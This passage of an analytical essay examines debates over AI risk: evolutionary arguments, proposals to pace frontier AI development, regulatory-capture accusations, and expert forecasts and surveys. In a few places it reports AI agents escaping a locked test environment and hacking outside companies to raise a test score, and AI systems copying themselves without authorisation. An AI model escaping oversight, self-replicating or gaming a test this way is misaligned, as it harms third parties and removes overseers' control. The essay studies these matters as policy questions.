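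In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as the variety of dogs shows. He added that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison with dogs is fair, but the one with chess computers is weak, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no opportunity to escape control, however well it plays.

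In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied with more direct evidence. *Reply to Boudry* cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. An ecosystem scenario requires self-copying, among other things, but self-copying does not show that any population of AI systems is already evolving.

That month OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. The agents had not evolved through generations of competition, so the incident gives little support to the Darwinian argument. It does weaken the reassurance that domestication offers, because people had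 chosen the agents' goal and supervised their training, and the agents still did serious damage in pursuing that goal.

The scientists also appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that we should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that refusing a technology also does harm, and blamed opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Both arguments are about how much evidence should be enough to act, not how probable dangerous AI evolution is. The two sides make similar practical recommendations, and Boudry supports the scientists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

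### Cooperation and projection

Other biologists have asked whether evolution could unite people and AI. In past transitions, separate organisms became parts of a single one, as when free-living bacteria became the mitochondria inside our cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that something similar could happen if people and their devices affected each other's success and parents passed the contents of their devices on to their children. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) also presents a merger as possible, but says a good outcome would depend on how societies govern AI.

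The condition about inheritance matters most. Mitochondria benefit from a healthy cell because they reproduce only when it does. Companies copy AI models across data centres regardless of how many children the users have, so AI systems do not yet share people's reproductive interests. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's 2025 announcement *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* describes research on a less demanding possibility, that agents pursuing their own benefit can learn to cooperate. Hendrycks would accept this, but he objected that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out.

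Boudry also offered a psychological explanation for fear of AI. He argued that we are evolved creatures who project our own drives onto machines, and that the word "goal" encourages this because it covers both an animal's will to live and a program's narrow target. By itself, this explanation concerns only the people who are afraid, and one could equally say that optimists project the obedience of simple tools onto AI. But Boudry supported it with an argument about the machines. Deception evolves when deceivers leave more copies of themselves than honest rivals do, and he argued that no such selection occurs when a language model produces a false statement. Hendrycks would reply that companies do make more copies of systems that please their users, even when they do so with falsehoods.

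A political version of the charge is that people who fear AI are really describing capitalism. Hendrycks is open to this charge because he compares successful AI systems to businesses that steal trade secrets and deceive regulators. The Russian conservative Nikolai Danilevsky had similarly dismissed Darwin's struggle for existence as an English doctrine. That was a weak objection to Darwin, since animals may compete whatever the English believe. The charge against Hendrycks is even weaker, because AI companies do compete in a market. If the market causes the danger, that is a reason to look for a remedy in regulation rather than to doubt the danger.

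Other nineteenth-century arguments have reappeared almost unchanged. In 1863, as Boudry and Friederich recall, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Some technologists now welcome AI as humanity's rightful successor. Hendrycks answered them much as Huxley had answered believers in evolutionary progress, by denying that evolution aims at anything good and urging people to resist it.

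### The case for pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories that day in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown, but wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.

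In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the main argument for acting early, that slowing down would take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, which nobody can arrange at the last minute.

Amodei (2026) went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and warning that commercial competition could cause a "race to the bottom". The problem resembles that of Wynne-Edwards's fishing fleets, where each fleet does best by catching more while the others hold back.

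A simple model shows when an agreement could help. Two equally strong companies each gain 50 units if both slow down or both race. If only one races, it gains 70 and leaves the other 30. The risk of disaster is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. To find each company's expected result, subtract the risk multiplied by the loss that the company would suffer in a disaster:

| Loss in a disaster | Both slow down | Race while the other slows | Slow while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
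|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 15 | 30 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 300 | 35 | 25 | −15 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 500 | 25 | −5 | −45 | −50 | Slow down, whatever the other does |

In the first row, a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would be better off slowing down, but each gains by breaking the agreement, so they need penalties. In the second row, each would keep to an agreement if it were sure the other would too, so inspections might be enough. In the third, they don't need an agreement. Two people with identical politics could therefore disagree about pacing because they differ on how harmful they expect a disaster to be.

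Amodei's later proposals address the first two situations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing. Evaluators could show whether a rival was keeping its word, and a law could punish one that cheated.

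### The case that rivalry defeats it

David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, centred his case against AI regulation on the argument that American law cannot bind Chinese companies. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several tests and was the first Chinese model to top one ranking of coding ability, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

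If American AI companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the American lead will be gone in a year. A government that expects this may refuse to slow development even if it takes the risk of disaster seriously, because if it slowed down, it would still bear much of that risk and would lose its influence over how people use the technology.

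Kimi K3 is good evidence that the race is close. But Congress had passed no general law on AI safety when the model caught up, so it offers little evidence that regulation would make the United States lose. We also can't predict from scores on coding tests how the Chinese government would respond to an offer of mutual restraint, because that depends on whether it also fears a disaster and whether each country could check what the other was doing.

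Amodei shares much of Sacks's concern. He rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced technology. In the example above, if restrictions held Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the American lead would last two years instead of one. But the two policies may conflict, since a government under such restrictions has less reason to trust the country imposing them. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The hotline shows that they can cooperate on something, though reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than giving up an advantage.

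### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them, often to keep out smaller rivals. Sacks first accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said harmed startups.

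The Decoder links the quarrel to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection. That support is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a company might back such a law whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to burden competitors. The law's details count against the charge, since its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts nearly all startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company engaged with the substance of policy.

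Sacks had a better argument a year later, about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks objected that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. The arithmetic supports him. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach the limit. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Congress could meet the objection by raising the limit or adding a revenue test like California's, so it is a reason to change the bill but not to reject pacing.

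Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred holding companies legally liable for harm over a system of government approval. Liability would increase the loss a company expects from a disaster, which in the model above can make slowing down the better choice. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability would work less well for the largest disasters, which most worry supporters of pacing.

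In September Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's calls for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture. He had already replied in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). Judging a regulation by its contents is the right test, and the dispute over the 10²⁵ limit shows that a proposal can fail it whatever its author intended.

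Critics on both left and right distrusted the AI companies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on the conservative website The Patriot Post, told them to stop pretending that they needed an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". The worry is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow development could also agree to keep prices high. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

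Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point about a race to the bottom and then examined his interests. Anthropic was winning the race, had just finished two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies competed with Anthropic, also responded favourably, and they had less reason to protect its lead. All three might still benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

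Besides questioning motive, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that outside monitors would achieve little without the kind of government penalties that back bank regulators. Amodei partly met this objection in his November essay by proposing legislation. He also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. This is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to let them in. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement without penalty.

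Sacks faced the same kind of accusation. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and suggested that his influence over regulation deserved as much suspicion as Anthropic's. His investments are a reason to check his claim about startups, but they do not change how much it costs to run 10²⁵ calculations.

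### Who has what at stake

Every group in these disputes has both declared commitments and interests that could bias its members:

| Group | Declared commitments | What its members could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates and their funders | Preventing catastrophes | Donations, influence and, for some funders, shares in AI companies |
| Company leaders and shareholders | Safe and useful AI, American leadership | Sales, share prices and protection from new rivals |
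| Accelerationists, who want faster development, and investors | Economic growth, freedom from regulation | The value of startups and other investments |
| Critics who put present harms first | Protecting workers, privacy and minorities | Research money and public attention |
| National security officials | Military strength, staying ahead of China | Budgets and access to the best models |

The groups overlap. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given millions of dollars to Hendrycks's centre, and the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder with such a stake could gain if the public trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, but could lose if fear of AI led to strict limits on Anthropic and its rivals alike.

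Political labels are poor predictors of positions on pacing AI development. Sacks and Musk have both worked for Donald Trump, but they disagreed about Amodei's September proposal. Their business interests differ more than their politics, since Musk runs a company that builds advanced AI, while Sacks has invested in startups. They may also disagree because Musk, as the head of such a company, sees its accidents first-hand. Trump's administration was also divided in practice. It loosened regulation, but Amodei credits the White House with an accord in favor of placing evaluators inside AI companies. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Hoffman, an investor and prominent Democratic donor, defended Anthropic against Sacks.

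Open-weight models were another source of disagreement. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending them. In a statement, the company warned about misuse and authoritarian governments but said it had never advocated a ban. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free open-weight models threaten its income. Open-weight models also make pacing harder, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

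Critics who put present harms first have challenged the focus on future catastrophes. In 2023, when an earlier open letter called for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues attributed its outlook to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions now. They also objected on grounds that did not depend on anyone's philosophy, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. These harms deserve attention, but they do not make a later catastrophe less likely, and some measures, such as outside audits, could address both problems.

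People who agree that AI is dangerous also accuse each other of reasoning badly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", or thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He cited sensational social media accounts and demands for extreme action without enough evidence to justify it. His criticism may fit some campaigners, but it doesn't address the arguments of more careful ones. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology* complained that Amodei had dismissed as a "hidden assumption" a claim his opponents had argued for at length. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

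National security officials can oppose even companies that want to beat China. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models carry out domestic mass surveillance or control weapons without human involvement. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging the companies to resist the military's pressure, although their employers stood to gain the business.

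## Forecasts, expert surveys and structured debates on AI risk

Everyone in the disputes over AI has something to gain or lose, but listing those interests does not show how much of the disagreement they cause. Researchers have looked for the causes by having opponents work together, surveying AI developers and scoring old predictions. The older disputes lacked the check that scoring provides, because neither Huxley nor Kropotkin ever had to put a number and a date on his beliefs.

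### Twenty-two forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between people who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of predicting geopolitical events. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

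| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 experts in the field | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts in the field |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
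| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The estimates in the table are medians. The groups argued for two months, but the gap between their estimates hardly narrowed, and many participants did not attribute their small revisions to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap. The groups mostly agreed about whether powerful AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

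By Bayes' theorem, a sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%. Three independent studies with a ratio of 6 each would be enough, but it was hard to find questions whose answers would provide such evidence soon. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. The institute calculated that one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents.

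One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. An invented example shows how even a good question can leave forecasters far apart. A concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 20% sees a 40% chance that testers will find such abilities, and would move to 26% if they did and 16% if they did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% sees a 5% chance of a finding, and would move to 0.5% or 0.1%. Both are consistent, because each person's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. If the testers find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate quadruples, yet the gap grows from 19.9 points to 25.5. Measuring disagreement in percentage points can therefore hide a large change of mind by someone who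 started near zero.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. AI systems have since copied themselves without authorisation in the experiments that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited against Boudry. Asking the original sceptics for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether they meant it. George Williams passed a similar test when he softened his opposition to group selection after biologists found the unequal sex ratios that he had earlier said would be evidence for it.

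### Worldviews and company

The institute traced much of the disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Large mammals, for example, died out after humans reached new continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

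A reader commenting on the institute's summary suspected the concerned group of bias, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. Another reader thought the group favored theory because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide. That is plausible, so the group's style of argument is weak evidence of bias. But long arguments about the future often fail, regardless of who makes them or why.

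Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds about AI risk. This could be sensible, since informed peers may have noticed something important, or it could be conformity. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. The project therefore compared two social circles as well as two opinions. It did not test whether the participants' party politics mattered.

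The participants may have been unusually hard to persuade, because the institute had chosen them for disagreeing strongly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when each theory holds. That is harder to learn about a catastrophe, because nobody can stage one in a laboratory.

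*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorted the arguments of guests on a popular podcast into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traced the disagreement over extinction risk mainly to beliefs about causes, such as whether engineers can design safety into a complex system or whether such systems develop behaviour that nobody planned. If this is right, opponents could share values and still disagree. But people arguing in public often choose reasons they expect to persuade others, so a transcript may not include the guests' own reasons for their views.

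### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimates come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated it several times since 2016. In 2022 the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Of those who answered the relevant question, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more.

Because the response rate was so low, worried researchers may be overrepresented. If they were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share of researchers who give extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance would fall from 48% to about 32%, still almost a third of the field.

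In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was raised by a minority who gave very high probabilities.

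Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. The survey's leader replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings had made the survey's methods look less robust than they were. The published version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, adds that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Comparing response rates is useful but limited, because it can be done only for known traits, such as where researchers work, and not for how much they fear AI.

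The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Estimates that can shift by 69 years with the phrasing are too rough for fine comparisons, and the estimates for extinction may be no more reliable.

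Another team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that most researchers are not fixated on extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) has a result of this kind as its headline. The results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

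*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and two more years of progress in AI.

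### Knowledge, employers and politics

In a study that Intelligibberish cites, Severin Field surveyed AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with safety arguments. Of those surveyed, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals.

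People may be unconcerned because they know little about the argument, or they may know little because they find it far-fetched and so have little reason to read more. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, so for them at least, a lack of knowledge did not explain the low estimate.

There is less evidence on how researchers' views relate to their employers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would cause explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews cannot show why the two groups differed. Company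 researchers may gain financially from expectations of explosive growth, but they also see systems that outsiders do not, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join a company.

A 2025 survey described by Tech Brew (2025) found a pattern closer to plain self-interest. Among respondents in the AI industry, 25% said companies should be free to train models on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics' views were closer to the public's, and they were even more likely than the public to want the original creator's permission. However, three-quarters of the industry respondents did not choose the answer that would best suit their employers.

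In the same survey, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. By November 2026, more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their figures does not measure the change.

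Unlike the surveys of anthropologists on tribal conflict, none of these findings relates researchers' estimates of risk to their politics, so they cannot show whether left-wing researchers fear AI more than right-wing ones. Pollsters do ask the American public about party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% held that view in October 2026 and that the concern was bipartisan. This makes it less likely that fear of AI signals loyalty to one party, but AI researchers are not a representative sample of the public.

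### Scoring the forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
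|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for a test of very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters', for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers', for solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' forecast came from the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which had over 1,000 respondents. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast was far too slow. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

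Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the choice of period matters. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the medians were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%, but they underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. The misses Todd counted are also not independent, so ten misses may reflect one mistake. Someone who wrongly expects the general trend to slow will be wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together.

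People who expected very fast progress made errors too. "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and for publishing the shortfall.

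Company leaders had the most obvious financial reason to exaggerate, but Todd calculates that a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Anyone who ignored them because of their interests would have done worse. The leaders could see unreleased models and knew their own spending plans, and this knowledge apparently outweighed the temptation to boast. They have no comparable advantage in predicting whether society will cope with what they build.

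In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that shows how much experts, superforecasters and members of the public each revise their views. The institute corrected the panel's first report after readers noticed that one question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement rather than to say how likely they thought an outcome was.

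The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, about halving the gap between them. The public, whose forecasts had also been the least accurate, moved only from 7.18 to 7.25. We should expect experts and superforecasters to move closer together if they honestly weigh the same news from different starting points, though superforecasters may also have been copying the experts.

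### Why being right about progress is not being right about danger

Todd's review does little to vindicate the concerned group, even though nine of the 11 sceptics in 2023 were superforecasters. The probability of catastrophe depends on whether powerful AI arrives and how likely catastrophe is if it does. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Dividing their 0.12% estimate of catastrophe by 90% gives a risk of about 0.13% if it arrives, compared with about 23% for the concerned group. Even if the sceptics had become certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would have risen only to about 0.13%.

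The misses still weaken the sceptics' case somewhat, because it relied partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, and AI has changed quickly. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, which could raise the second probability. But a person can be badly wrong about when AI will solve hard problems in mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it. The panel's superforecasters, for example, raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than the experts did, yet 69.8% of them expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

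Forecasters also get constant practice at predicting capabilities, because new test scores appear every month, but they get none at predicting extinction. Years without an extinction provide almost no evidence about the risk. If the concerned group spread its 20% evenly from 2023 to 2100, it would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only about 2%, so reaching 2030 safely would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Smaller accidents and tests of dangerous behaviour are more informative, which is why both groups in 2023 wanted to see them.

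### Changed forecasts and common ground

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speedup. The whole team now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate of the speedup, which METR said could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

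Other forecasters had expected a much longer wait. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition required AI to outperform top professionals at most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The later dates do not show that these forecasters ignored the evidence, because they were forecasting a broader ability than AI research and answered before METR made its estimate.

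Opponents can also find that they agree on more than their readers suppose. In late 2025, several of the people who wrote "AI 2027" published a joint text with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend, and they supported more transparency and outside auditing. They still disagreed about how soon such systems would arrive, and each side had already published predictions on that question that can be checked against later events.

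## Warning signs and how far each can be trusted

Most readers of a scientific dispute cannot search the participants' letters or reanalyse their data, so they have to judge from published texts whether an author has distorted the evidence. Eight signs from the disputes over cooperation and competition can help. Each also appears in sound work, so finding one is only a reason to look more closely.

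### How an author treats evidence

Some authors test unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones. When Gould recalculated Morton's averages, he left out some Native American skulls under a rule that he did not apply to the other groups. Uneven standards can also be justified. A result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence deserves more doubt, and, as Rudner argued, a higher standard is reasonable where a mistake would do great harm. Readers can check by finding a study with a similar design whose result the author liked and seeing whether the author raised the same objection to it.

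One warning sign is a reported result near the edge of the range that plausible methods would give. The m-value measures this for analyses of the same data, but readers can look for something similar in a model's assumptions. The complete takeover in Maynard Smith's haystack model, for instance, is about as unfavorable to altruism as an assumption can be. An unusual method may still be the best one, as when one analyst adjusts for age and most do not. Readers can check by changing the method and seeing whether the conclusion holds, as David Sloan Wilson did with the haystack model. It also helps to know whether the author gave a reason for the choice before seeing the result.

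An author may judge the same evidence differently for different audiences. Lewontin, for example, signed the letter that mentioned the Nazi gas chambers, but soon afterwards told a student newspaper that sociobiology was not a racist doctrine. Such a difference may be innocent, because a joint letter rarely matches every signer's view. Two statements may also concern different evidence, as Kropotkin's remarks about Severtsov apparently did. Readers can check exactly what each statement refers to, and compare the dates in case the author changed their mind.

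### How an author builds an argument

Authors sometimes present separate claims together, so that evidence for one seems to support the rest. The grouse experiments, for instance, supported Wynne-Edwards's claim about territories but hardly tested his claim about group selection. If claims depend on each other, though, evidence for one does support the other. Readers can check which claims the evidence supports by listing them and asking, for each, how probable the evidence would be if that claim alone were false.

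An author may defend a weak doctrine because the main thesis needs it. Kropotkin's defence of the inheritance of acquired characters is an example, although many evolutionists who did not share his politics also believed in it. He also wrongly counted the botanist Johannsen as a supporter, which is a stronger warning sign. Readers can check whether people with no stake in the thesis accept the doctrine, and whether the author describes its support accurately.

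Some authors never say what observation would change their minds. Lewontin's 1975 remarks on research into human nature, for example, implied that no study of the time could have changed his. Others make promises that only look like tests. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot observe what a company believes.

The lack of a stated test means little in a short article, because few authors have room for one. Some true claims also yield few predictions that anyone can check early, particularly claims about events that can happen only once. Readers can infer what a claim rules out, or look at how its author reacted to the last big surprise in the field.

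### How an author answers opponents

An author may object to a claim's consequences instead of its errors, as Simpson did when he warned that Gerard's view of evolution threatened freedom. Authors may also treat an opponent's motives as proof that the opponent is wrong, as E. O. Wilson did when he attributed his critics' views to their Marxism. Both kinds of remark can be legitimate when the question is how much proof to demand or whether to take someone's word.

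People with good arguments make such remarks too, so we should cross the remarks out and see what is left. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture". Without that phrase, we still have his argument that the rules impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb but the makers of small custom models cannot. Supporters of the legislation have to answer that argument whatever they think of Sacks.

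Explaining people's positions by their motives is weakest when the same motive would fit any position. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI wanted to contain China. If that motive could lead someone to support or oppose a slowdown, it can't help us decide which side is right.

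### Signs of health

Readers should put more trust in criticism that comes from an ally, such as Maynard Smith's criticism of E. O. Wilson's thousand-year rule, because an ally has less reason than an enemy to invent a flaw. Allies' reasons still need checking, since they can have private quarrels or may want to seem independent.

A concession is better evidence of sincerity when it involves a sacrifice. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development "even at a cost". The endorsement required little sacrifice, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Anthropic gave up more when it later decided to delay training its next model by six weeks, because rivals could use the time. Even so, a company might accept a six-week delay for the good publicity.

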